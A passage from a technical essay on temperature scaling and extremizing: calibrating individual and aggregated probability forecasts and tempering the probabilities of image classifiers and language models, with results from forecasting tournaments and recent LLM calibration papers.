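| 50% | 3/9 | a third each of 25%, 50% and 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 2/9 | half 25%, half 50% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| 10% | 1/9 | all 25% | 25% | 25% |

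The forecaster in this example is overconfident at every level except 50%, although her errors are as likely to understate the odds as to overstate them. She forecasts 90% only when an error raises her estimate, so all of her 90% forecasts are too high. Tempering at T = 2 corrects her whole record almost perfectly.

The general formula is simple if the well-founded log-odds and the errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances τ² and σ². The best estimate of the well-founded log-odds is then the stated log-odds multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is tempering at

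T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the table the two variances are equal, so T = 2. The exact correction to the probabilities is slightly stronger, which is why 63.4% is a little above 62.5%. Under the same assumptions, if the judge states her probabilities twice with fresh errors, the correlation between the two sets of log-odds equals the exponent β. Someone could therefore estimate the temperature before knowing any outcomes, provided random error is the only problem.

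Tempering lowers this judge's single-event Brier score from 0.241 to 0.229. Without the errors she would have scored 0.208. Tempering can't remove the remaining 0.021 because the errors have mixed events with different chances, which raises her refinement loss.

The same forecasts look underconfident when grouped by the probability the evidence supports. On questions where the evidence supports 75%, the forecaster states 50%, 75% and 90% equally often, for an average of 71.7%. Erev and colleagues used this to reconcile two bodies of research, and found both results in the same data when they reanalysed three studies. In studies of how people revise their opinions, experimenters group judgments by the objective probability, which they know, and generally find them too cautious. In calibration studies, researchers group judgments by the stated probability and generally find overconfidence.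 Correcting a forecast requires grouping by the stated probability, since that is the number available to the person correcting it.

Random error can also produce a hard-easy effect. If the judge knows nothing about a set of questions, her well-founded probability is always 50%, but two-thirds of the time the same errors make her state 75% for one of the two answers. Her average confidence is then 67% and she is right half the time, which is close to the result with the drawings. If her well-founded probability is always 90%, she states 75%, 90% or 96%, which average 87%, and is right 90% of the time.

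Critics replied that "overconfidence" in this account means something other than the bias psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction doesn't affect how to correct one judge's probabilities, but it matters a great deal with several judges, because averaging cancels independent errors but not a shared bias.

### Why an average of several judges is too cautious

Suppose two calibrated judges start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that favours "yes" by 3 to 1. Each correctly says 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. The average of the two forecasts is still 75%, so it must be sharpened with T = 0.5 to reach 90%. With three such judges, the combined odds are 27 to 1, or 96%. The lecture slides *Aggregating Forecasts* use the same Bayesian reasoning to argue that three forecasts of 75% should probably combine to more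 than 75%. But if all three judges had read only the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 75%.

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the average of differing calibrated forecasts is generally underconfident. A short calculation explains why. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) equals the forecast's variance. The average of two such forecasts therefore has a covariance with the outcome equal to the mean of their variances. The variance of the average is smaller than this, because the forecasts partly cancel when they disagree. The slope of the line that best predicts the outcome from the average is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is above 1. Events therefore tend to happen at rates further from the overall frequency than the average forecast.

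Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads estimates the chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but the two flips together justify 3/4. The average is 1/6 away from one half when it should be 1/4 away, so the slope is 1.5.

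Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extend the point to all weighted averages of different forecasts, including forecasts of quantities such as prices. They show that a rational forecaster could not arrive at the weighted average from any body of information, even when each individual forecast is consistent with some information.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two causes of the excess caution. The first is that the probability scale ends at 0 and 1, so random errors near the ends have more room to move a forecast towards 50% than away from it. In the example above, errors turned a well-founded 75% into 50%, 75% or 90%, which average 71.7%. Taking the median or averaging the log-odds gives 75% instead, so either method largely avoids the problem.

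The second cause also affects the median and the average log-odds. Each forecaster knows that she lacks some of the available information, so she sensibly gives a less extreme probability. When other forecasters have some of the information she lacks, the group has less reason for this caution than any of its members. Baron and colleagues show that one function, with different settings for the mean and the median, can roughly correct both distortions, and that comparing the mean with the median can help distinguish the two causes.

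Most of this research uses tempering for yes-or-no questions. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls the two-answer formula the Karmarkar equation, after a 1978 paper, and notes that researchers have used it to improve both individual and averaged forecasts.

### Evidence from a geopolitical forecasting tournament

The largest test came from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 of its questions. Their model treats each person's log-odds as a shrunken version of the well-founded log-odds plus random error. The resulting method averages the log-odds and multiplies the average by an exponent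 β, its only adjustable number.

This method had a better Brier score than the average probability, the median, and the average log-odds without sharpening. The exponents that fit the data ranged from about 1.16 to 3.92, which correspond to temperatures from 0.86 down to 0.26. All of these exponents sharpen the forecast, but by very different amounts. The lowest turns an average of 75% into 78%, and the highest turns it into 99%.

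Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that individual forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with about three percentage points of overconfidence, most of it in the most confident forecasts. So the model's assumption that each person's log-odds are too small is better understood as meaning that each person knows less than the group. A forecaster can still be calibrated, or even slightly overconfident, given what she knows.

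In a separate paper on combining probability forecasts, Satopää and other colleagues (2014) similarly conclude from the success of sharpening that forecasters probably differ because they are interpreting different information. If they were all making noisy measurements of the same probability, the best estimate would lie somewhere in the range of their forecasts. Sharpening can take the combined forecast outside that range, and this improves accuracy.

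### Where the factor of √3 comes from

A fitted exponent depends on the questions and people in the data. Neyman and Roughgarden instead look for a factor that is safe when nobody knows how much the experts' information overlaps. They assume that the experts share a starting estimate m, that each reports her honest best estimate given m and what she has learned, and that the person combining the reports knows m. The rule moves the average away from m by a factor d:

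combined estimate = m + d × (average − m)

The analysis also assumes a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that new information helps less the more one already has. Without some condition like this, no rule can guarantee anything. Suppose two experts each see one flip of a fair coin, and the question is whether the flips differ. Their two observations together determine the answer, but each expert alone can only say 50%, so their reports are useless.

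Neyman and Roughgarden measure success by squared error. Someone with all the experts' information would improve on m by some amount, and the question is what share of that improvement a rule can guarantee in the worst case. The proof begins with the fact that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the experts minus a term for how much they disagree. The condition then puts a lower limit on the disagreement: if two experts each lack much of what they know jointly, their estimates have to differ. The limit contains an adjustable number a. For a large number of experts k, keeping only the leading terms, the guaranteed share is

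(2d − d²/(4a)) / k, provided that a + 1/(4a) ≤ 2/d

For a given d, the share rises with a, so the best choice makes the two sides of the condition equal. That gives d = 8a/(4a² + 1) and a share of 64a³ / ((4a² + 1)² k). This is largest when a² = 3/4, which makes d = √3 ≈ 1.73 and the share (3√3/2)/k, or about 2.6/k. For smaller groups the factor is lower:

| Experts | Factor d | Share guaranteed by one expert chosen at random | By the plain average | By the average moved away from m by d |
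|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Many | about 1.73 | 1/k | about 1.87/k | about 2.60/k |

The guarantee is weak for large groups. With 100 experts it covers only about 2.6% of the possible improvement, though the rule may do far better in practice. The factor is a compromise between 1, which is right if all the experts have the same information, and k, the number of experts, which is right if each has an independent piece that adds equally to the total. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other rule can guarantee more for two experts, but they leave open whether a nonlinear rule could do better for larger groups. Neyman stresses in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that the improvement over plain averaging depends on knowing the starting estimate.

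The rule also differs from tempering because it adjusts the estimates themselves rather than their log-odds. With a starting estimate of 50%, it would turn an average probability of 90% into 119%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 instead (T = 0.58) gives 97.8%, which is a valid probability, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

### The debate over sharpening by default

The theorem changed the mind of Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who had been comparing ways of combining forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sevilla had recommended averaging log-odds but was wary of sharpening the result, because an exponent chosen after the outcomes are known may fit only those outcomes. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tentatively recommended Neyman and Roughgarden's factor as a default, since their formula sets it without looking at outcomes. He tested it on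 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight:

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average probability, sharpened by a fitted factor of 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Average log-odds, sharpened by a fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Average log-odds, moved away from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
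| Average log-odds, moved away from 36% by the same factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The factor from the theorem did as well as one fitted to the outcomes. Moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", doubled the improvement in the Brier score. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) also describes moving an average directly away from a prior probability as the more precise form of sharpening. Unlike tempering, this can change which answer has the highest probability. With a factor of √3, for example, an average of 45% becomes 52%, because 45% is above 36%. Sevilla was more hesitant about this version, partly because he knew the 36% only in hindsight.

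Alex Mennen replied that even odds are an equally arbitrary starting point. If forecasters move away from a shared starting estimate because they hold different evidence, sharpening should start from that estimate. The historical rate is probably closer to it than 50% is. Mennen suggested using the final forecast from an earlier round of the same question as the starting point, or the forecasts of well-calibrated people with no special knowledge of the subject.

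Neyman doubted that the share of possible improvement was the best measure for probabilities and questioned what the "prior" means in this way of combining forecasts. He thought that people should ultimately choose the factor from data. He also suspected that a fixed factor is not ideal, because experts whose forecasts are close together probably share more information, so their average needs less sharpening.

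The strongest practical objection came from Simon M, who had written the script Sevilla adapted for his test. By Metaculus's own measure, its community forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident from then until the debate in 2021. Sharpening would have helped the earlier forecasts, but that was a poor reason to expect it to help future ones. Simon M also argued that forecasters who can see each other's forecasts already share some of their information, so sharpening should help less.

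Simon M's tests also showed that it is easy to sharpen too much. On about 850 Metaculus questions, an exponent of 2.5 improved the Brier score of the average log-odds only from 0.117 to 0.116 and worsened the log score from 0.371 to 0.387. Sevilla then tried 1.5 and found that it beat the other methods. He estimated about a 70% chance that an exponent fitted to the last 100 questions would beat no sharpening on the next 100. Simon M simulated that procedure and found it slightly better than no sharpening, but the difference was barely visible over the most recent 200 or so questions.

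A separate dispute was over whether to average probabilities or log odds before sharpening. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts who each give 50% to a different one of three answers and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds of each answer separately gives 32.5% to all three, which adds up to only 97.5%. Rescaling brings each to a third, but the result still depends on how one divides up the answers.

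Tempering has the same weakness. Sharpening (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) at T = 0.5 raises the first answer to 47%, but merging the other two into a single "no" before sharpening lowers it to 31%. Anyone fitting a temperature therefore has to settle the list of answers first. In Sevilla's test, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds mattered much less once he had sharpened both, with Brier scores of 0.112 and 0.111.

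### Choosing the direction

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to make an average forecast less extreme, and finds that the best combination of forecasts doesn't always sharpen the average. The individual judges may already be overconfident, and if they share the same evidence and the same bias, averaging their forecasts will not correct this.

The direction of the correction therefore depends on how people arrived at the probability. Suppose that each judge says 90% when her own evidence supports only 75%, starting from even odds. Alone, she needs T = 2. The right temperature for the average of several such judges depends on whether their evidence overlaps:

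| Judges who each say 90% | Correct probability if they share the same evidence | Temperature | Correct probability if their evidence is independent | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 96% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 75% | 2 | 99% | 0.5 |

When two judges are independent, their overconfidence exactly offsets the evidence that the average leaves out, so no correction is needed. Real groups fall between the two halves of the table. A record of a group's past averages shows the net effect without measuring the overlap, as long as the group's size and the kind of question stay about the same.

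## Experiments on models whose probabilities can be read

A researcher who can run a model on her own computers can read its answer distribution directly. For a multiple-choice question, she labels the options A, B, C and so on, and stops the model just before it writes its answer. By then the model has computed a logit for every possible next token. Applying the softmax to only the logits of the option letters gives a probability for each option. She can then fit T on a calibration set, a set of questions with known answers kept separate from the test questions, and measure how T changes the test scores.

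### Image and text classifiers

Guo and colleagues tempered networks that sort images and documents into categories. They chose the temperature with the best log score on the calibration set and measured ECE on separate test data. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5% before tempering and 1.3% after. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, tempering reduced ECE from 6.3% to 2.0% for one large network and from 5.5% to 1.9% for another. Tempering failed to reduce ECE only on a set of news articles, where the network was already well calibrated and ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

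More flexible corrections did no better overall. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each category, the multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as using a single temperature. A full linear correction fitted noise in the calibration set and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%. Most of the calibration error in these networks came from their overall level of confidence, which a temperature adjusts.

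Guo and colleagues also offered an explanation for the overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. During one stage of training on the 100-category photographs, the log score on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was becoming less calibrated even as it became more accurate.

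They suspected a trend towards worse calibration in larger and more accurate networks. Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the trend had not continued. The best image classifiers of 2021 were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones before tempering, and they were still better calibrated after each network had been tempered with its own temperature. Tempering therefore removes a network's average excess or shortage of confidence, but the calibration error that remains depends on the network's design. The amount of training data made little difference to this remaining error. For one network, ECE after tempering stayed near 1.8% whether it had first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

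### Language models trained to follow instructions

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This second stage often makes calibration worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that a single temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration.

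The largest recent set of fitted temperatures comes from *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). The paper studies "decision models", which read a situation, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. A company might use one to route a customer's complaint to the right team. The best-known is Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe. Geuter and colleagues asked whether ordinary open models could do the same job if the probabilities were read from their answer letters. Ignoring all other tokens loses little. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, put 99.99% of its probability on the listed letters.

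They fitted a temperature by the log score for each of three question types: choosing among options, yes or no, and rating on a scale. They tested the results on 2,352 new questions. Their main measure, called Capability, runs up to 100 and averages a score for accuracy with a score for calibration based mostly on ECE, so it isn't a Brier score. The table gives the temperatures for the questions with a choice of options, both for the models as downloaded and after Geuter and colleagues had trained them to make decisions:

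| Model | T as downloaded | Capability before and after tempering | T after decision training | Capability before and after tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.96 | 72.9 → 79.6 | 1.47 | 81.9 → 84.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.84 | 65.4 → 75.4 | 1.19 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.38 | 78.2 → 79.0 | 1.01 | 81.2 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.38 | 59.0 → 63.6 | 0.86, reset to 1 | 66.6 → 66.6 |

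The downloaded Gemma models gained the most because they were by far the most overconfident. For yes-or-no questions, the larger one needed T = 7.24, which turns a probability of 99.9% into 72%. Tempering alone brought it level with Jev, which scored 80.1.

Geuter and colleagues also compared the Gemma models with their versions from before instruction training. Given the same plain prompt, the instruction-trained 31B model was overconfident by 15 percentage points on average and needed temperatures between 4.2 and 6.0. The earlier version was underconfident by 2 points, with fitted temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8. This fits what Kadavath and colleagues had found, but it doesn't hold for every model. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3.5-4B was overconfident by less than 1 point, and the earlier version by 10.

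Such strong flattening lowers scores on questions where the model was rightly confident. The larger Gemma model correctly answered all 160 questions testing whether a model handles the word "not" correctly. Tempering lowered its score on them from 100 to 94.3, because a single temperature per question type flattens the answers to easy questions too. On 35 questions about chance events with exact known probabilities, its score fell from 76.3 to 52.5. A temperature of 6 or 7 pushes almost any distribution close to an even split, including those that were roughly right.

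### Temperatures below 1

After decision training, many of the temperatures fitted to the Qwen models on the calibration set were below 1, which would sharpen their probabilities. When Geuter and colleagues applied this sharpening, Capability fell from 81.2 to 81.0 for the larger model and from 66.6 to 64.6 for the smaller one, so they set a minimum temperature of 1.

The rule is hard to defend in general. The first of those drops is negligible, and Geuter and colleagues adopted the rule after seeing results on the test questions. The calibration set is a more likely cause. Its questions came from the same pool as the training questions, and a model usually does better on familiar material, so it can look underconfident there and still be overconfident elsewhere. For a later version of the models, Geuter and colleagues fitted the temperatures on kinds of task absent from the training data.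 All twelve temperatures were then above 1, and the smaller Qwen model's temperature for choice questions was 1.29 instead of 0.86. The training had changed too, so the calibration set may not account for the whole difference.

Sharpening clearly helped in another experiment. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a program that helps a language model question somebody, such as a patient or a murder suspect, before it settles on an answer. The program keeps a list of unresolved points, asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each reply. The language model supplies evidence only as labels ("likely", "neutral" or "unlikely"), which the program converts into weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The program ends with a probability for each possible diagnosis or culprit.

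Echarghaoui and colleagues tempered these distributions with a leave-one-out method. For each case, they fitted T by the log score on all the other cases and applied it to the one they had left out. On medical cases, all five language models needed temperatures above 1. On detective cases, all three models they tested needed temperatures below 1. The Brier score improved in all eight combinations:

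| Cases | T | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3.91 | 0.869 | 0.683 |
| Medical | 2.76 | 0.681 | 0.600 |
| Medical | 1.53 | 0.507 | 0.493 |
| Detective | 0.47 | 0.494 | 0.444 |

The rows show four of the eight combinations. The first row's score of 0.869 is worse than the 0.75 that an even split over four answers would get. The same program was overconfident about illnesses but underconfident about the murderers in the detective cases. A rule against sharpening would have left the detective cases' scores unchanged.

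The tempered probabilities apply to the program's ranking, but the language model selects the final answer after receiving the program's conclusions, and it doesn't always select the top-ranked one. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the program's top diagnosis was right in 62.9% of the medical cases and the model's final choice in 73.6%. On the detective cases, the program's top suspect was right 63% of the time and the final choice 47%. Using the tempered probability as the confidence in the final choice would therefore be too cautious for the diagnoses and too confident for the suspects.

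### Questions with exact probabilities

In most calibration tests, only the correct answer is known, so estimating a frequency takes many questions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Decision*, avoided this problem by writing questions about dice, draws, hidden states and selective evidence for which they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. They used small decision models based on Qwen3.5. For the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, they fitted a temperature of T = 1.99 on separate data.

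On 96 such cases, tempering lowered the expected Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550 and ECE from 0.213 to 0.089. Zhu and colleagues compute the Brier score by adding up the squared errors over all the answers, even when there are only two. The score improved in all six categories of question, with gains ranging from 0.030 for puzzles about selective disclosure to 0.126 for everyday evidence. The 96 cases are 48 questions, each with the options in two different orders, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

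Tempering made the model's answer worse in one case. A prize is behind one of three doors, the player picks a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door, which is empty. The prize is then behind the player's door with probability 1/3 and behind the other closed door with probability 2/3. Before tempering, the model gave 34.9% and 65.1%, which is almost right. Tempering changed these to 42.2% and 57.8%, and the expected Brier score for the case rose from 0.445 to 0.460. The best temperature for that question would have been about 0.9.

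These results seem to conflict with those of Geuter and colleagues, who found that tempering made a Gemma model do worse on questions with exact probabilities. The difference in temperature probably explains much of the conflict. At T = 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75%, while at T = 6 it becomes 59%. A model that needs T = 6 on ordinary questions may be far less overconfident on questions about dice, and one temperature can't suit both.

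### When the questions change

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the mildest test of whether a fitted temperature still works on different questions. They took French questions from seven kinds of task and added errors that people make when typing quickly, by dropping apostrophes, removing accents or replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. In the heavier version they changed about 10% of the words, or 5% where they dropped apostrophes. They fitted one temperature per model on 840 correctly spelled questions and applied it to 3,360 others.

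The table gives the Brier scores for the heavier version. All of them use the many-answer form, even for the two of the seven tasks that have only two answers. In the last column, a spelling checker corrected the text before the model processed it, and the same temperature then adjusted the probabilities.

| Model | Correct spelling, no tempering | Altered spelling, no tempering | Altered spelling, tempered | Spelling repaired, tempered |
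|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.370 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.317 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.276 | 0.289 | 0.287 | 0.279 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.516 | 0.512 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.394 | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.316 |

The temperature carried over to the misspelled questions for all six models. Tempering improved the Gemma models' results by several times as much as the misspellings had harmed them. The Qwen models started out better calibrated and gained little. For two of the three Qwen models, correcting the spelling helped more than tempering did. The new temperatures that Yu and colleagues fitted on the misspelled questions were close to the old ones.

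This was a small change, however, since the questions and answers stayed the same and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Even so, it affected calibration in some probability ranges in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. When Qwen3-14B gave its preferred answer a probability between 40% and 50%, it was right 51% of the time with correct spelling and 34% with altered spelling.

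The differences between the seven tasks were much larger than the effect of spelling. On one group of correctly spelled reading questions, Qwen3-32B was right 96% of the time with an ECE of 11%. Since it was wrong on only 4% of the questions, overconfidence can account for at most 4 points of that ECE, so its probabilities must have been mostly too low. On one group of product reviews whose ratings it had to guess, Qwen3-14B was right only 49% of the time, with an ECE of 30%. A single temperature for all seven tasks averages over errors like these.

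Geuter and colleagues tested a harder change, fitting temperatures on their own calibration questions and applying them to six public datasets. Tempering sometimes made calibration worse. For the downloaded Qwen3.6-27B, one fitted temperature raised ECE from 0.065 to 0.089. The version of Qwen3.5-4B without instruction training was overconfident by 10 points on the test questions, but the temperatures fitted on the calibration questions were between 0.98 and 1.13, far too close to 1 to correct that.

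Minderer and colleagues had found something similar with images when they fitted temperatures on clean photographs and applied them to photographs with added blur, noise and other defects. With or without tempering, calibration generally got worse as the defects became more severe, though more slowly for the newest networks.

The medical and detective cases are the extreme example. With the same program and some of the same language models, the best temperature was above 1 for the medical cases and below 1 for the detective cases. Using a medical temperature on the detective cases would flatten distributions that were already too flat. Echarghaoui and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume one temperature will work across tasks.

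*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models revise their confidence when they receive advice. The researchers first asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of many cities. They tempered its probabilities with T = 3.3, which gave the lowest ECE and turns a probability of 99% into 80%. After tempering, ECE was 0.09 and the Brier score was 0.15. An ECE of 0.09 is high for the best temperature, so a good part of the miscalibration must have been of a kind that tempering can't fix.

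They then used 3.3 throughout their later experiments, including for the model's confidence after it had read another model's supposed answer. They compared its change in confidence with the change Bayes' theorem requires, and concluded that the model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. That comparison depends on the temperature, T. Advice that is right 70% of the time should move the log-odds by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, but the measured movement is the model's raw movement divided by T. With T = 2 instead of 3.3, the same raw logits would show a 65% larger reaction. If the model is more or less overconfident after advice than before it, some of the apparent overreaction or underreaction comes from the choice of T. Fitting a separate temperature to answers given after advice would show whether this is the case.

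### Matching the right answer or matching people

The aim so far has been to give the correct answer a well-calibrated probability. Some researchers instead want a model's distribution to match the spread of answers that people give. A test designer, for example, might want to know how many pupils will choose each wrong option before trying the test on pupils.

Predicting the correct answer and matching pupils' answers can require very different temperatures. Suppose a model puts 90% on one of two answers and is right on 90% of such questions, while only 60% of pupils choose the right answer. The model's distribution needs no tempering to predict the correct answer, but matching the pupils requires T = 5.4, which lowers 90% to 60%. Using the flattened distribution to predict the correct answer would raise the expected single-event Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18.

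In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) pursued the second aim by comparing 18 instruction-trained models with real test-takers on multiple-choice questions about reading, American history and economics. The larger models were much too confident to resemble the test-takers, and tempering made their distributions more like the human ones. Tempering can change how unsure a model is, but not the order in which it ranks the answers. The models' answers were only weakly related to human response patterns, and the researchers advised against using them in place of a pilot study.

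The distinction also matters when choosing a calibration set. Geuter and colleagues trained their models partly on datasets in which many people had voted on the same question, such as whether a comment was offensive. The spread of votes is a reasonable target for such questions because they have no single correct answer. But a temperature fitted to those votes gives no information about how often the model will be right on questions of fact.

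### Tempering compared with training for calibration

Instead of correcting a model's probabilities afterwards, a developer can try to train the model to give better ones. Geuter and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3.5-4B. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only a final layer that turns its internal state into probabilities, using a different training objective each time. They measured ECE on the six public datasets before and after fitting one temperature:

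| Training objective | ECE before tempering | ECE after tempering |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Log score | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Log score plus a penalty based on ECE | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Focal loss | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| Rewards and penalties, with an option to abstain | 0.076 | 0.094 |

Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already handles well. The ECE-based penalty is the medium-strength version of several tested. In the last row, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns nothing, so it is best to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 75%.

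After tempering, the six rows are nearly the same. None of the objectives tested, including several not in the table, beat the ordinary log score by more than 0.01. Tempering removed most of the difference between the worst objective and the rest. The abstaining objective looked best before tempering, at 0.076, but the fitted temperature made it worse, which is another sign that the calibration questions differed from the test questions. Its advantage might be real but hidden by a temperature fitted to the wrong questions.

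Training the whole model made more difference. For Gemma 4 31B, Geuter and colleagues trained small additions to all the layers, with the ordinary log score as the objective. Their calibration scores convert back into these values of ECE:

| | Neither | Tempering only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard choice questions | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

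Fitting a single temperature took seconds and removed about as much miscalibration as training the model on hundreds of thousands of questions. Doing both worked better than doing either alone. Training also made the model more accurate, which tempering can't do. A developer who needs more accurate answers has to train the model anyway, and should then fit a new temperature, because the old one of about 6 would be far too high.

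TypeSafe says that it trained Jev with a special form of reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. On the 96 cases with exact probabilities, Jev had an expected Brier score of 0.595. The small model tested by Zhu and colleagues scored 0.628 before tempering, which was worse than Jev, and 0.550 after, which was better. On 111 difficult questions from a public benchmark, the tempered model scored 0.347 and Jev 0.358, but there were too few questions to establish which was better. The systems differ in size, training data and much else, so these results don't show how well Jev's training method works. They do suggest that a special method isn't necessary to reach Jev's level of calibration.

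Geuter and colleagues also show how a scoring rule can undo good calibration. The public leaderboard for these systems counts a yes-or-no answer as wrong if its probability lies between 20% and 80%. The software they released therefore moves every probability in that range to 19.9% or 80.1%, whichever is nearer. Brier wanted to prevent this kind of shading in 1950. If a calibrated model gives a probability of 55%, the move raises its expected single-event Brier score by 0.063.

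### Closed models

Unlike most closed models, Jev returns a probability for every option, so Geuter and colleagues could temper it like any other system. Using their calibration questions, they fitted temperatures of 1.73 for choices, 0.69 for yes-or-no questions and 2.37 for ratings. After they reset the 0.69 to 1, tempering lowered Jev's Capability from 80.1 to 78.8. Across the 21 public systems they tested, tempering raised the score of nine, lowered the score of three, and left nine unchanged because the rule had reset all their temperatures to 1. Most of these systems had already been trained for the task, so they had less overconfidence to remove. The same may be true of a closed model that its provider has already calibrated.

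The experiments give a reason to try tempering on closed models that return no probabilities, but they don't show what temperature T to use. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B are similar in size, appeared in the same year and had similar scores after tempering. Yet on choice questions, one needed a temperature of 6 and the other 1.4, and nothing visible from outside the models would have revealed this difference. A temperature chosen using an open model could therefore be wrong by a factor of four for a closed one, and even be on the wrong side of 1.

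In nearly all these experiments, the model answered at once, so reading the answer letters also avoided a complication that most closed models now have. The strongest closed models write out a long chain of reasoning first, which has usually settled the answer by the time they reach it. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A on 70% of attempts and to B on 30%, and each time it then writes the chosen letter with a probability of 99%. Its answer distribution is about 70% to 30%, but the logits from any single attempt show 99%, so recovering the 70% takes repeated attempts.

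Geuter and colleagues had a mild form of this problem even with full access to their models. When a model's first answer was uncertain, they let it write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, then averaged the log-probabilities from before and after the reasoning. The temperatures fitted to the immediate answers did not work for these averages, so they had to fit a separate set.

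## Experiments that estimate a hidden distribution from repeated answers

The usual way to estimate a hidden distribution is to ask the model the same question n times in separate conversations, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count. If seven of ten answers mean A and three mean B, the estimate is 70% to 30%. This doesn't require the model's logits, and it works for models that reason before they answer. It takes n times as much compute as a single answer, and ten answers can only give estimates in steps of 10%.

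Grouping answers is easy when the model picks from listed options. With an open question, "Paris" and "It's Paris" have to count as one answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had another language model reduce longer replies to short standard answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and grouped two replies if each implied the other. They checked 100 questions and found the grouping 94% accurate. Most errors split up replies that all amounted to "I don't know". Wrongly splitting a group makes the distribution look flatter than it is, and wrongly merging two groups makes it look sharper.

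### The loss from counting only n answers

Let π be the hidden distribution and f the observed frequencies. Each attempt gives answer k with probability π_k, so f_k equals π_k on average and has variance π_k(1 − π_k)/n. Adding up the variances gives the average squared distance between the two distributions:

average of ||f − π||² = Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k)/n = (1 − ||π||²)/n

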